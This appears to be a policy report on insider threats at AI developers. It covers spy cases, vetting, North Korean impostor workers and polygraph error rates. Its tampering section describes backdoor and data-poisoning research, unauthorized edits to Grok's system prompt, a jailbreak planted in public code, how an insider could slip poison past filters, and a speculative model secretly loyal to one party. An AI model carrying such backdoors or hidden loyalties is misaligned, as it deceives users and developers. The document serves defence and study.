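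Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) recounts that a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, found a cultural cause: agents regarded security rules as bureaucratic and security work as bad for their careers. The Senate committee had found much the same at the CIA, where a trained officer who had served abroad became a "member of the club". The inspector general adds that the FBI kept looking for its spy at the CIA partly because it was reluctant to suspect its own staff.

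### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor, which let him open and move files unrelated to any investigation of his own. Administrators often need such access to keep a network running. He copied a large collection of documents on US surveillance, flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave them to journalists. He identified himself days after the first article appeared.

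Some official estimates say Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, but officials acknowledged that they might never know exactly what he had taken. His office in Hawaii had not yet installed newer monitoring software. Because Snowden gave the material to the press, foreign governments could read what the journalists published without recruiting anyone, and American voters could read it too. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records exceeded what the law allowed, and Congress ended it that year. The NSA responded to the leak with a two-person rule for some administrators' work.

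### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Saudi officials wanted to identify people who criticized the kingdom on Twitter, often anonymously. In 2014 and 2015 they cultivated Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running. Dorsey & Whitney's *June 11 Supreme Court Update* reports that Abouammo allegedly received $300,000 for his help. Prosecutors said that Alzabarah looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. An email address, phone number or internet address from such a search can be enough to identify a dissident.

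Twitter learned of Alzabarah's activities late that year. Managers questioned him and put him on leave, and the next day he flew to Saudi Arabia, where US prosecutors cannot reach him. Abouammo had already left the company. When FBI agents visited his Seattle home in 2018, he produced a fake invoice to make a payment look like consulting income.

A jury convicted the former Twitter employee in 2022 on charges that included acting as an unregistered foreign agent. He received more than three years in prison, though an appeals court later ordered a judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the count about the invoice because prosecutors had charged it in California, although he committed the offense in Seattle, according to Bloomberg Government's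 *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling, which came more than ten years after the events, did not affect the spying charges.

### What carries over to AI companies

Twitter resembles an AI developer more closely than the other organizations do. It was a private company whose staff held no security clearances, and it gave an engineer access to far more data than his job required. AI companies mostly lack the conditions under which the older cases occurred.

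The law protects nuclear weapons data more strongly than most of an AI developer's methods. The United States treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment someone creates it, and people who disclose it to a foreign power can go to prison for life. Most of an AI developer's methods are protected only by contracts and trade-secret law, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer also known as Leon Ding. Ordinary employees also often move between AI companies and take their experience with them, whereas physicists at Los Alamos in 1945 had no competing American bomb project to join.

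Governments can also investigate in ways that companies cannot. Codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall, and the CIA used a special legal power to get Ames's bank records. A developer without government help would have to rely on colleagues' reports and its own computer logs. Good logs could help a great deal. Investigators of the CIA's losses could list the 198 employees who had access to the betrayed cases, while the FBI could not make such a list. A company that logs every access to its model weights, and has someone read the logs, would start in a better position than either agency.

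A small, cleared workforce offers less protection against spies than it seems to. Ames and Hanssen had both passed background checks, and their colleagues' trust in fellow insiders protected them for years. AI companies hire quickly, and many of their employees share a cause and a social circle, so managers there could easily trust insiders too much as well.

Copying has become easier, but large amounts of data can still be harder to steal than small ones. After Ames returned to Washington from Rome in 1989, he had to leave papers in hidden spots, and he complained to the KGB that he could deliver very little that way. A cap on outgoing data could similarly hinder a thief of model weights. It would do little to protect a short algorithmic secret, just as a limit on paper would not have protected the names of ten agents.

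The recipient of a stolen training method still has to build something with it, as the recipients of Fuchs's description of a bomb did, but stolen weights are already a finished product. History Today suggests that gaining a year or two may have made little difference to a nuclear standoff that lasted decades. In AI, that would be a long time because training methods improve quickly.

Ames was valuable to the KGB partly because he stayed at the CIA and kept learning new secrets. An insider who copies model weights needs to succeed only once, so an investigation as slow as the CIA's would identify the thief long after the weights were stolen.

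## Tampering with models and misuse of unreleased ones

An insider can do harm by altering a model as well as by copying it, and the company may go on selling the altered model without knowing. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Routine tests of ability tend to reveal sabotage, but they may miss subversion because a subverted model can work normally for almost everyone almost all the time.

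### Where an insider could alter a model

Developers first train a language model on a vast collection of text (pretraining), then on a smaller set of examples that show how it should respond (fine-tuning). Before release, they add a system prompt.

| Point of attack | What an insider could change | Why the change is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Add or edit documents in the collection | The collection can run to trillions of tokens, far more than anyone can read |
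| Training code | Introduce errors into the programs that run the training | Training runs often fail or disappoint for innocent reasons |
| Fine-tuning data | Add examples that teach a bad response | The examples come mostly from private sources and probably get less checking |
| System prompt | Add or delete an instruction in the live product | The edit leaves the weights untouched, so tests of the model alone cannot reveal it |

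A reviewer can read ordinary software line by line, but a trained model's behavior is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can find unwanted behavior just by reading them.

Outsiders can tamper with some pretraining data. In 2025 a security researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on that text, which gave users a way to get around its safeguards. Tampering with fine-tuning data usually requires inside access. An insider may also be able to study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them.

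Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned that someone might replace the whole weights file with a model trained elsewhere than that someone might edit the weights directly. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so crude damage from direct edits appears as a sudden drop in performance.

### The ByteDance training runs

The most detailed public allegations of insider sabotage at an AI developer concern ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that ByteDance was suing a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) over alleged attacks on its training infrastructure. ByteDance had dismissed Tian in August 2024, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). An internal notice that November dated the attacks to June and July and attributed them to anger over how the team shared its resources.

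ByteDance also said that rumors of 8,000 affected chips and losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated, and that the attacks affected only one team's research. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026) reports that the first court treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his internship wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

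Tian said on a podcast that month that another intern had been taking over colleagues' computing power and shutting down their programs, and that managers had done nothing. He said he responded by using a program written by GPT to stall or stop that intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He accepted the damages but denied poisoning anything.

Five people then published a very different account under their own names. They say the trouble lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected two projects. They allege that altered code made training go wrong while the logged values looked normal, and that other changes kept engineers from replaying a failed run to find the cause. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault, according to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026).

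These are one side's allegations, and Tian had not answered them in detail by mid-October. 凤凰网科技 checked the public profiles of three of the witnesses and found that all three had been ByteDance interns, which helps confirm their identities but is weaker evidence for their allegations. But even by Tian's account, an intern could interfere with a colleague's training jobs several times before anyone stopped him.

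In a separate Beijing case, a court sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. Wang had deleted 89 terabytes of company data in 17 hours to make room for private work, according to 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026). His aim was apparently selfish rather than hostile, and a deletion on that scale is much easier to notice than a subtle change.

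### The changes to Grok's system prompt

The clearest cases of tampering with a live product come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025 users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

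Someone changed Grok's prompt again in May 2025, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Nearly two days later, xAI said an employee had made the change without authorization and bypassed its code review (Newsday, 2025). The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks to stop employees from changing them without review. xAI didn't name the employee in either incident, so outsiders have only its account of who made the changes and why.

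Both changes came to light because they were easy to spot. Users could read the prompt that was changed in February. In May the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about South African farmers. She concluded that someone had added a set response and mistakenly made it appear far too often. An instruction limited to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

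Publishing prompts helps only if the published text matches the live one. When Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed its prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line in that prompt was missing from xAI's published history. Staff were updating the public copy by hand. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI and Anthropic were publishing their chatbots' system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were not.

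### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

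The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got an amount of training text proportional to their size. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, got half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each of these documents contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the poisoning worked, the model would write normally until it met the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

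The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training text, an attacker would have had to supply about 600 times as much. The attack worked on the largest models even though they had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

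The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

The pretraining result covers a narrow kind of behavior, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure and does little damage. The researchers did not test whether such a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger) would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, although Banerjee and Aarne take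 the study to suggest that a few samples could poison a model of any size.

In its summary, Anthropic argued that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting chosen documents into a developer's training data. An employee who prepares that data would not face this difficulty, and 250 documents would fit in a file of a few megabytes. Anthropic also thinks defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen what to add. An insider could reduce that advantage by adding the documents after the inspection.

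### Models with a hidden loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne consider a secret loyalty the most serious long-term danger. A model with a secret loyalty would covertly advance a particular person's or government's interests in many situations, without needing a trigger. A chief executive might use such a model, for example, to influence public debate or to run agents that quietly served private interests.

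This is still a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for anyone, though later models might have both. They also think it's unclear whether an attacker could create such a specific loyalty through pretraining data alone. Ordinary backdoors are already feasible, and a broad political bias is easier to find because it appears whenever someone asks the right questions.

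Junior engineers could try to tamper with a model because they work directly on the training data. But senior executives may be able to override security controls, pass off unusual access as legitimate work and influence any internal inquiry. A security team that reports to the chief executive would find it hard to investigate a senior executive.

Every developer decides what its models should favor, so it is also hard to say when a bias counts as a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne concede that editorial standards and enforced loyalty are already hard to tell apart in human organizations. Secrecy is probably the most practical criterion, because users can at least judge a bias that the company has disclosed.

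### Staff misuse of internal models

An employee can also misuse a model without altering it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) discusses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public models. Researchers have good reasons to make them. Anthropic used one to measure how much its Mythos Preview model could help people with virology procedures, because a model that refused such questions would have shown very little. But an employee with access to it could ask for help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

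Internal models are often ahead of public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. An employee who misused it in those weeks would have had a tool that the targets' security staff could not get.

A dishonest employee gains little from misusing an unreleased model if a public one would help nearly as much. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how much more help the unreleased model gives, count the employees and contractors who can use versions with weaker safeguards, and state whether they log every interaction.

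California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models explicitly calls for protection against insider threats, but it applies only to companies that sign it. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators the details of their safeguards in confidence, because a public description could help someone evade them.

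### Defenses against tampering

In code review, a colleague reads each change before it takes effect. This failed at xAI when reviewers missed the February change, and again when the employee responsible for the May change bypassed them. Joint approval, if software enforces it, can prevent employees from bypassing reviewers, but it can't prevent reviewers from missing a problem. Review also covers only the changes submitted for it, and Tian's former colleagues allege that he replaced system files directly.

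Signed provenance records show where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. They rely on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. A company can record the hash of an approved model, sign the record with a secret key so others cannot forge it, and have its servers regularly check the running model against the record. This would catch a swapped model, and the same method could catch an unapproved system prompt.

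Hashes are less useful during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving a record of every training step would take an impractical amount of storage. A signature proves only that a file is the one the company approved, so if someone poisoned the training data, the resulting model would still have a valid signature.

Tamper-evident logs record who changed what, and even an administrator cannot alter them undetected. One method is write-once storage, where entries cannot be erased. Logs can shorten an investigation, though they do not prevent tampering. If the former colleagues' account of events at ByteDance is right, a reliable record of file changes could have saved its engineers months of looking for what seemed to be random faults. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging each item's source and every edit or filter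 applied to it. If a model wrote the item, the log should identify the model.

Data audits look for the poison itself, mostly with automated filters. To show how accurate these would have to be, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If the 250-document result held at that scale, an attacker could still succeed by supplying about 290 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the data. A stricter filter would probably throw out more good text too. In one experiment they cite, an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

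An insider who understands the filters is even harder to catch. Developers can split the filtering work among several teams so few people know all of it, though this slows the work and may make the filters worse. They can also plant known bad samples to check that nobody has weakened a filter.

Testing the finished model can also reveal tampering. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that testers could find a well-hidden backdoor just by trying different prompts. They think examining the model's internal workings is more promising, but still unreliable. So they also recommend monitoring models in use and limiting what they can do unsupervised, in case earlier checks miss tampering.

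## Background checks, clearances and continuing vetting

Even a developer that guards its models well must give some people access to them. Vetting helps the developer choose those people. It means checking a person's identity, history and circumstances before and during access. A private company can learn far less about an applicant than a government agency can, because the law limits what the company may ask and the company cannot search intelligence files.

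### A private employer's background check

A typical American check begins with identity. Federal law requires employers to examine documents that show a new employee's identity and right to work in the United States. Many also use E-Verify, a federal website that compares the details with government records. The employer, or more often a background-check firm, then asks universities to confirm degrees and former employers to confirm past jobs. Many former employers confirm only dates and titles because they fear lawsuits.

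The employer next searches court records for convictions. This search can miss some, because American court records are spread across thousands of counties and most private employers cannot use the FBI's national fingerprint database. The employer also calls references chosen by the applicant. Finally, it asks the applicant to declare conflicts of interest, such as a second job, a stake in a competitor or a relative who works for one.

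These checks are cheap, and they catch false degrees and recent fraud convictions. But Kessler, the fictional engineer who stole model weights, would have passed them all. Kessler had a real degree, real job titles and no convictions, and a former employer who confirms only dates would not have mentioned the feuds. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider commercial checks insufficient for AI developers because they cannot identify people who are open to blackmail or in contact with foreign intelligence.

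### Legal limits on screening

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers most background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm, not only credit reports. The employer must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy so that they can point out errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. An employer that hires investigators to look into suspected misconduct doesn't need permission, but it must give the employee a summary of the findings if it acts on them.

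California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has a stricter law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an employer must disclose the nature and scope of an outside firm's inquiry, and the applicant may ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who co-founded a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, since a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a candidate. His objection is reasonable where a report would reveal an informant, but weaker where the report contains only public records, since mistaken identity is most likely there.

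Fair-chance laws control when an employer may ask about an applicant's criminal history. In California, an employer with five or more staff must wait to ask until it has made a conditional job offer. It must then weigh how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job, and let the applicant respond. A recent conviction for selling an employer's data would be a good reason to deny someone access to model weights. California also bars most employers from checking applicants' credit, but it exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which probably include many engineering jobs at an AI developer.

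The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests to applicants or using them for routine checks on staff. A company may ask an employee to take one while it investigates a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was lost and the company has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The employee can refuse, and the company cannot dismiss anyone just for refusing or failing.

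The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets employers process criminal records only where EU or national law specifically allows it. An applicant's consent rarely counts as a legal basis, because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. Employers therefore need another legal basis for each check and must collect no more than the job requires. A developer with offices in San Francisco and Paris cannot run the same check on everyone, even if both offices have access to the same model weights.

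### How a US security clearance differs

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how the United States makes that decision. An agency first sponsors the applicant, usually after a conditional job offer. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. The agency runs quick database checks and may then let the applicant start work on an interim clearance. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects records and, for more sensitive positions, interviews the applicant and people who know them.

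A trained official called an adjudicator weighs the file against national guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt and drug use, then decides the case. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological exam. Agencies face different risks, so one may accept an applicant whom another would refuse. Rejected applicants may be able to appeal.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It now uses continuous vetting, which automatically and regularly searches databases for signs of trouble such as arrests, suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves and update their questionnaire every five years. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires each agency to name the people responsible for alerts and to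 decide whether an alert calls for further investigation or changes its view of the person. If such a system had worked well in 1989, someone would have had to follow up on Aldrich Ames's unexplained money.

An AI developer cannot get security clearances for its staff merely because their work is sensitive. Individuals cannot apply on their own, and an agency can sponsor only people whose official duties require a clearance. Model weights are not classified, so guarding them is not such a duty. The company would also need a facility clearance, which is the government's approval for a firm to handle classified work and also requires a sponsor. A developer with defense contracts can obtain clearances for the people working on those contracts, but not for other staff who can access the weights. Foreign nationals are generally ineligible for clearances.

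The government could still help in other ways. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed several agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not specify what that help would be. Gekker and colleagues describe two possibilities. The government could extend the full clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run selected parts of it, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

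### The five Sensitivity Levels

The task force behind the SL5 standard has proposed a private substitute. Under this proposal, by Thiergart and colleagues, a developer would assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, which grade the security of a whole system.

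| Level | Checks on the person | What the person must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks | A standard confidentiality agreement and notice of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and with references | Giving notice of travel; rules on joint approval |
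| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Screening recurs every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also recurs when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs.

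At every level, staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", named after the government's clearance questionnaire. The government form covers ten years or more of a person's life, including debts, drug use, relatives abroad and some mental-health treatment. A private employer could not copy it unchanged because the Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, bars most medical questions before a job offer and restricts them afterward. Lying on the government form is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to an employer usually risks only being fired. Such full disclosure also seems excessive for an office manager at SenL-1, who could steal little.

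Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance but leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. The argument for private vetting is mostly practical, since a developer can start now, include foreign staff and avoid giving the government a say over whom it employs. The argument against it is that SL5 is supposed to stop the most capable states, which can give an agent a clean record, plausible references and a rehearsed life story. A private interviewer has little to check that story against, while a government may have information from intercepted messages or a defector.

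This objection seems strong at SenL-5 and weak at lower levels, where the likelier offender is an ordinary employee with a grievance. Government vetting would not solve the problem either, since it cleared both Ames and Hanssen. Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class personnel security. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also require a second person to approve critical operations on the weights.

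Just Security suggests a compromise in which the government keeps the intelligence and gives the developer only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, and the developer would not have to show candidates a report that the developer itself had never seen. But an engineer could lose their career because of a mistake that nobody was allowed to explain. Any such scheme would need at least to let the engineer appeal to someone who could read the intelligence.

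Gekker and colleagues surveyed more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society about AI security measures. Government-style background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

### North Korean workers under false names

An impostor can pass a background check by using the name of someone who would pass it. North Korea has used this method on a large scale. The FBI's warning *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) describes thousands of state-controlled workers in remote technology jobs, whose government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of their earnings. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024.

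A Nashville case shows how a remote worker can get hired under a stolen identity. American companies hired a man they knew as "Andrew M." and mailed laptops to what they thought was his home. The address belonged to Matthew Knoot, and the real Andrew M. was an American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Knoot plugged in the laptops and installed remote-desktop software, which a North Korean in China used to do the work while the companies saw a connection from Nashville. The companies paid more than $250,000 in wages in about a year, and later spent more than $500,000 examining and repairing their systems. Knoot's share was $15,100. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that he and another laptop host, Erick Prince, each received 18 months in prison in May 2026. Their separate schemes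 affected nearly 70 companies.

The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv sold stolen American identities, which North Koreans used to get jobs at 40 companies, and received five years in prison. The method has since spread and changed. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in job interviews. In October 2026, South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case of a North Korean IT worker at a South Korean company, according to *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026).

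Most of these workers want a salary, but they still endanger an AI developer. The FBI says they almost always take data, because their supervisors make most of them record their screens as proof of work. An impostor on a research team would therefore send those supervisors video of unpublished code and results without trying to steal them.

A criminal-record search on "Andrew M." would have returned the real man's record, so an employer also has to check that the applicant is the person named. The FBI recommends E-Verify, several forms of identification, and live verification. Each makes fraud harder, but some Americans are now paid to appear on camera, sit interviews and even submit fingerprints for the workers. An employer could hand new staff their laptops in person and later check that the person on video calls is the one who collected the laptop, so that a paid stand-in would have to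 keep appearing.

Many impostors reveal themselves after they start work. In 2026 the security company Huntress worked on five cases of suspected North Korean hires in technology, sales and medical jobs, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026). Two employees of one company had sent photos of Chinese identity cards in different names, but identical physical damage showed that both photos were of the same card. Three supposed Chinese nationals at an Australian business repeatedly logged in through services that hide a user's location. Fewer than half of their actions fell within business hours, and their activity peaked at 9 a.m. in Pyongyang, which is 8 a.m. in Beijing, so the timing alone could not show whether they were North Korean or Chinese.

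The FBI tells companies to combine many weak signs, including remote-control hardware attached to a laptop and bank details that keep changing. It advises against lists of suspicious names, which mostly hurt qualified applicants and victims of identity theft. It also warns that aggressive screening is unusually likely to raise false alarms.

### Why screening for spies produces so many false alarms

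Like the critical-path model, polygraphs flag mostly innocent people because offenders are so rare. The best-known illustration comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by the National Research Council of the US National Academies. It describes a hypothetical agency that polygraphs all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies. The examiners could set the test either to catch most of the spies or to avoid flagging most of the loyal staff.

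| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them are spies, or about one in 200. A short formula gives the same result. Let *p* be the share of spies among the staff, *s* the share of spies who fail the test, and *f* the share of loyal staff who fail it. Then:

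Share of spies among those who fail = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, which gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5%.

With the second setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The test still classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. Delaney and colleagues would accept a low number of flagged employees, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence that a developer is safe. The number means little alone, since the second setting flags only 41 people and misses most of the spies.

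The committee's example assumed a favorable accuracy score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score in the laboratory studies it reviewed was 0.86, and most of those studies tested people about a specific event, such as a staged theft. The committee expected general screening to be less accurate, partly because the questions are vaguer. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Supporters reply that the test deters some people and prompts others to confess. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on people believing that the test works, and Ames passed it while he was spying.

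The same test is much more useful when there are few suspects. Suppose that someone has copied a file, that only 20 people could have done it, and that the polygraph performs as in the first setting. Then *p* is 0.05, and the chance that a person who fails is the thief rises from 0.5% to about 21%. This is still far too low to justify firing anyone, but it may help investigators decide whom to look at first. The 1988 polygraph law fits this reasoning fairly well, since it forbids routine screening but allows tests after a specific loss.

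Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI developer's background checks, because nobody knows how many of its staff are dishonest or how many of those the checks would catch. But a developer controls what happens to the people it flags. Having 200 false alarms for every impostor may be acceptable if an odd login leads to a five-minute video call to recheck someone's identity, whereas suspending everyone flagged would wrong 200 people for each impostor found.

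## Foreign-national staff: coercion, export rules and discrimination law

Barring foreign-born researchers from access to model weights would exclude much of an American AI developer's staff. The first 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named at Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Lawfare, a legal website, estimates that roughly 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers were born abroad, and reports that people without US citizenship earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields.

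The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker counts researchers more directly, using papers accepted at a leading AI conference. In its 2022 data, 38% of the top researchers at US institutions earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures include university researchers, and a first degree doesn't establish citizenship, so they are only a rough guide to the staff of any one company. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) cites the tracker as evidence of growing dependence on Chinese talent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States has kept most of its top Chinese-origin AI researchers, but that a larger share of talented researchers now seem to stay in China from the start.

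### How a state can press someone abroad

Coercion was rare among the American spies in Herbig's records, but most of them were native-born or had passed a clearance investigation. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government may be easier to threaten.

The most direct method of coercion is to threaten relatives. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China, part of a Chinese government operation called Fox Hunt. The organizers flew his elderly father in from China to deliver the message. A note left at his house said his wife and children would be all right if he returned and served ten years in prison. Uyghur reporters at Radio Free Asia in Washington have also said that Chinese authorities detained their relatives because of their reporting.

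A government can also refuse to renew a passport. Uyghurs in several countries have said that Chinese consulates told them to return to China for a new one. An engineer on a work visa who cannot renew a passport may be unable to travel and may eventually have trouble extending the visa.

An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country. From 2018 to 2021, China barred two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving, apparently to pressure their father, a former bank executive wanted for fraud, to give himself up. An engineer who flies home for a wedding could be prevented from leaving in the same way.

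China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Some Western officials conclude that any Chinese citizen could be ordered to spy. The law doesn't specify how it applies to a citizen living in California, and it also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. Its wording may matter less than whether the Chinese government has a hold over the person, such as a relative it can detain. It can use that kind of pressure without the law, and would have little way to enforce the law in California otherwise.

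Talent programs offer researchers money, laboratories and titles to bring their expertise to a country. China's best-known one, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Many countries recruit scientists this way, and joining a program is usually legal if the researcher tells their employer. The danger comes when applicants rely mainly on someone else's technology to qualify. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked at Coca-Cola, stole formulas for the coatings inside drink cans and used them to seek a Thousand Talents award. She received a 14-year sentence in 2022. Prosecutors say that Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, also applied to a Chinese talent program.

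The evidence looks quite different depending on whether the question is how states treat people abroad or how they obtain technology.

| Method | Evidence that states use it on people abroad | Evidence that states use it to get technology |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening relatives | Strong, including US convictions | Weak, mostly inference from other cases |
| Refusing passports | Fairly strong, from many similar accounts | Inference only |
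| Exit bans | Strong, with named victims | Weak |
| Legal duty to help intelligence services | The text is public, but its use abroad is unclear | Inference from the text |
| Talent programs | Strong, since governments advertise them | Strong, including US convictions, but the programs reward rather than coerce |

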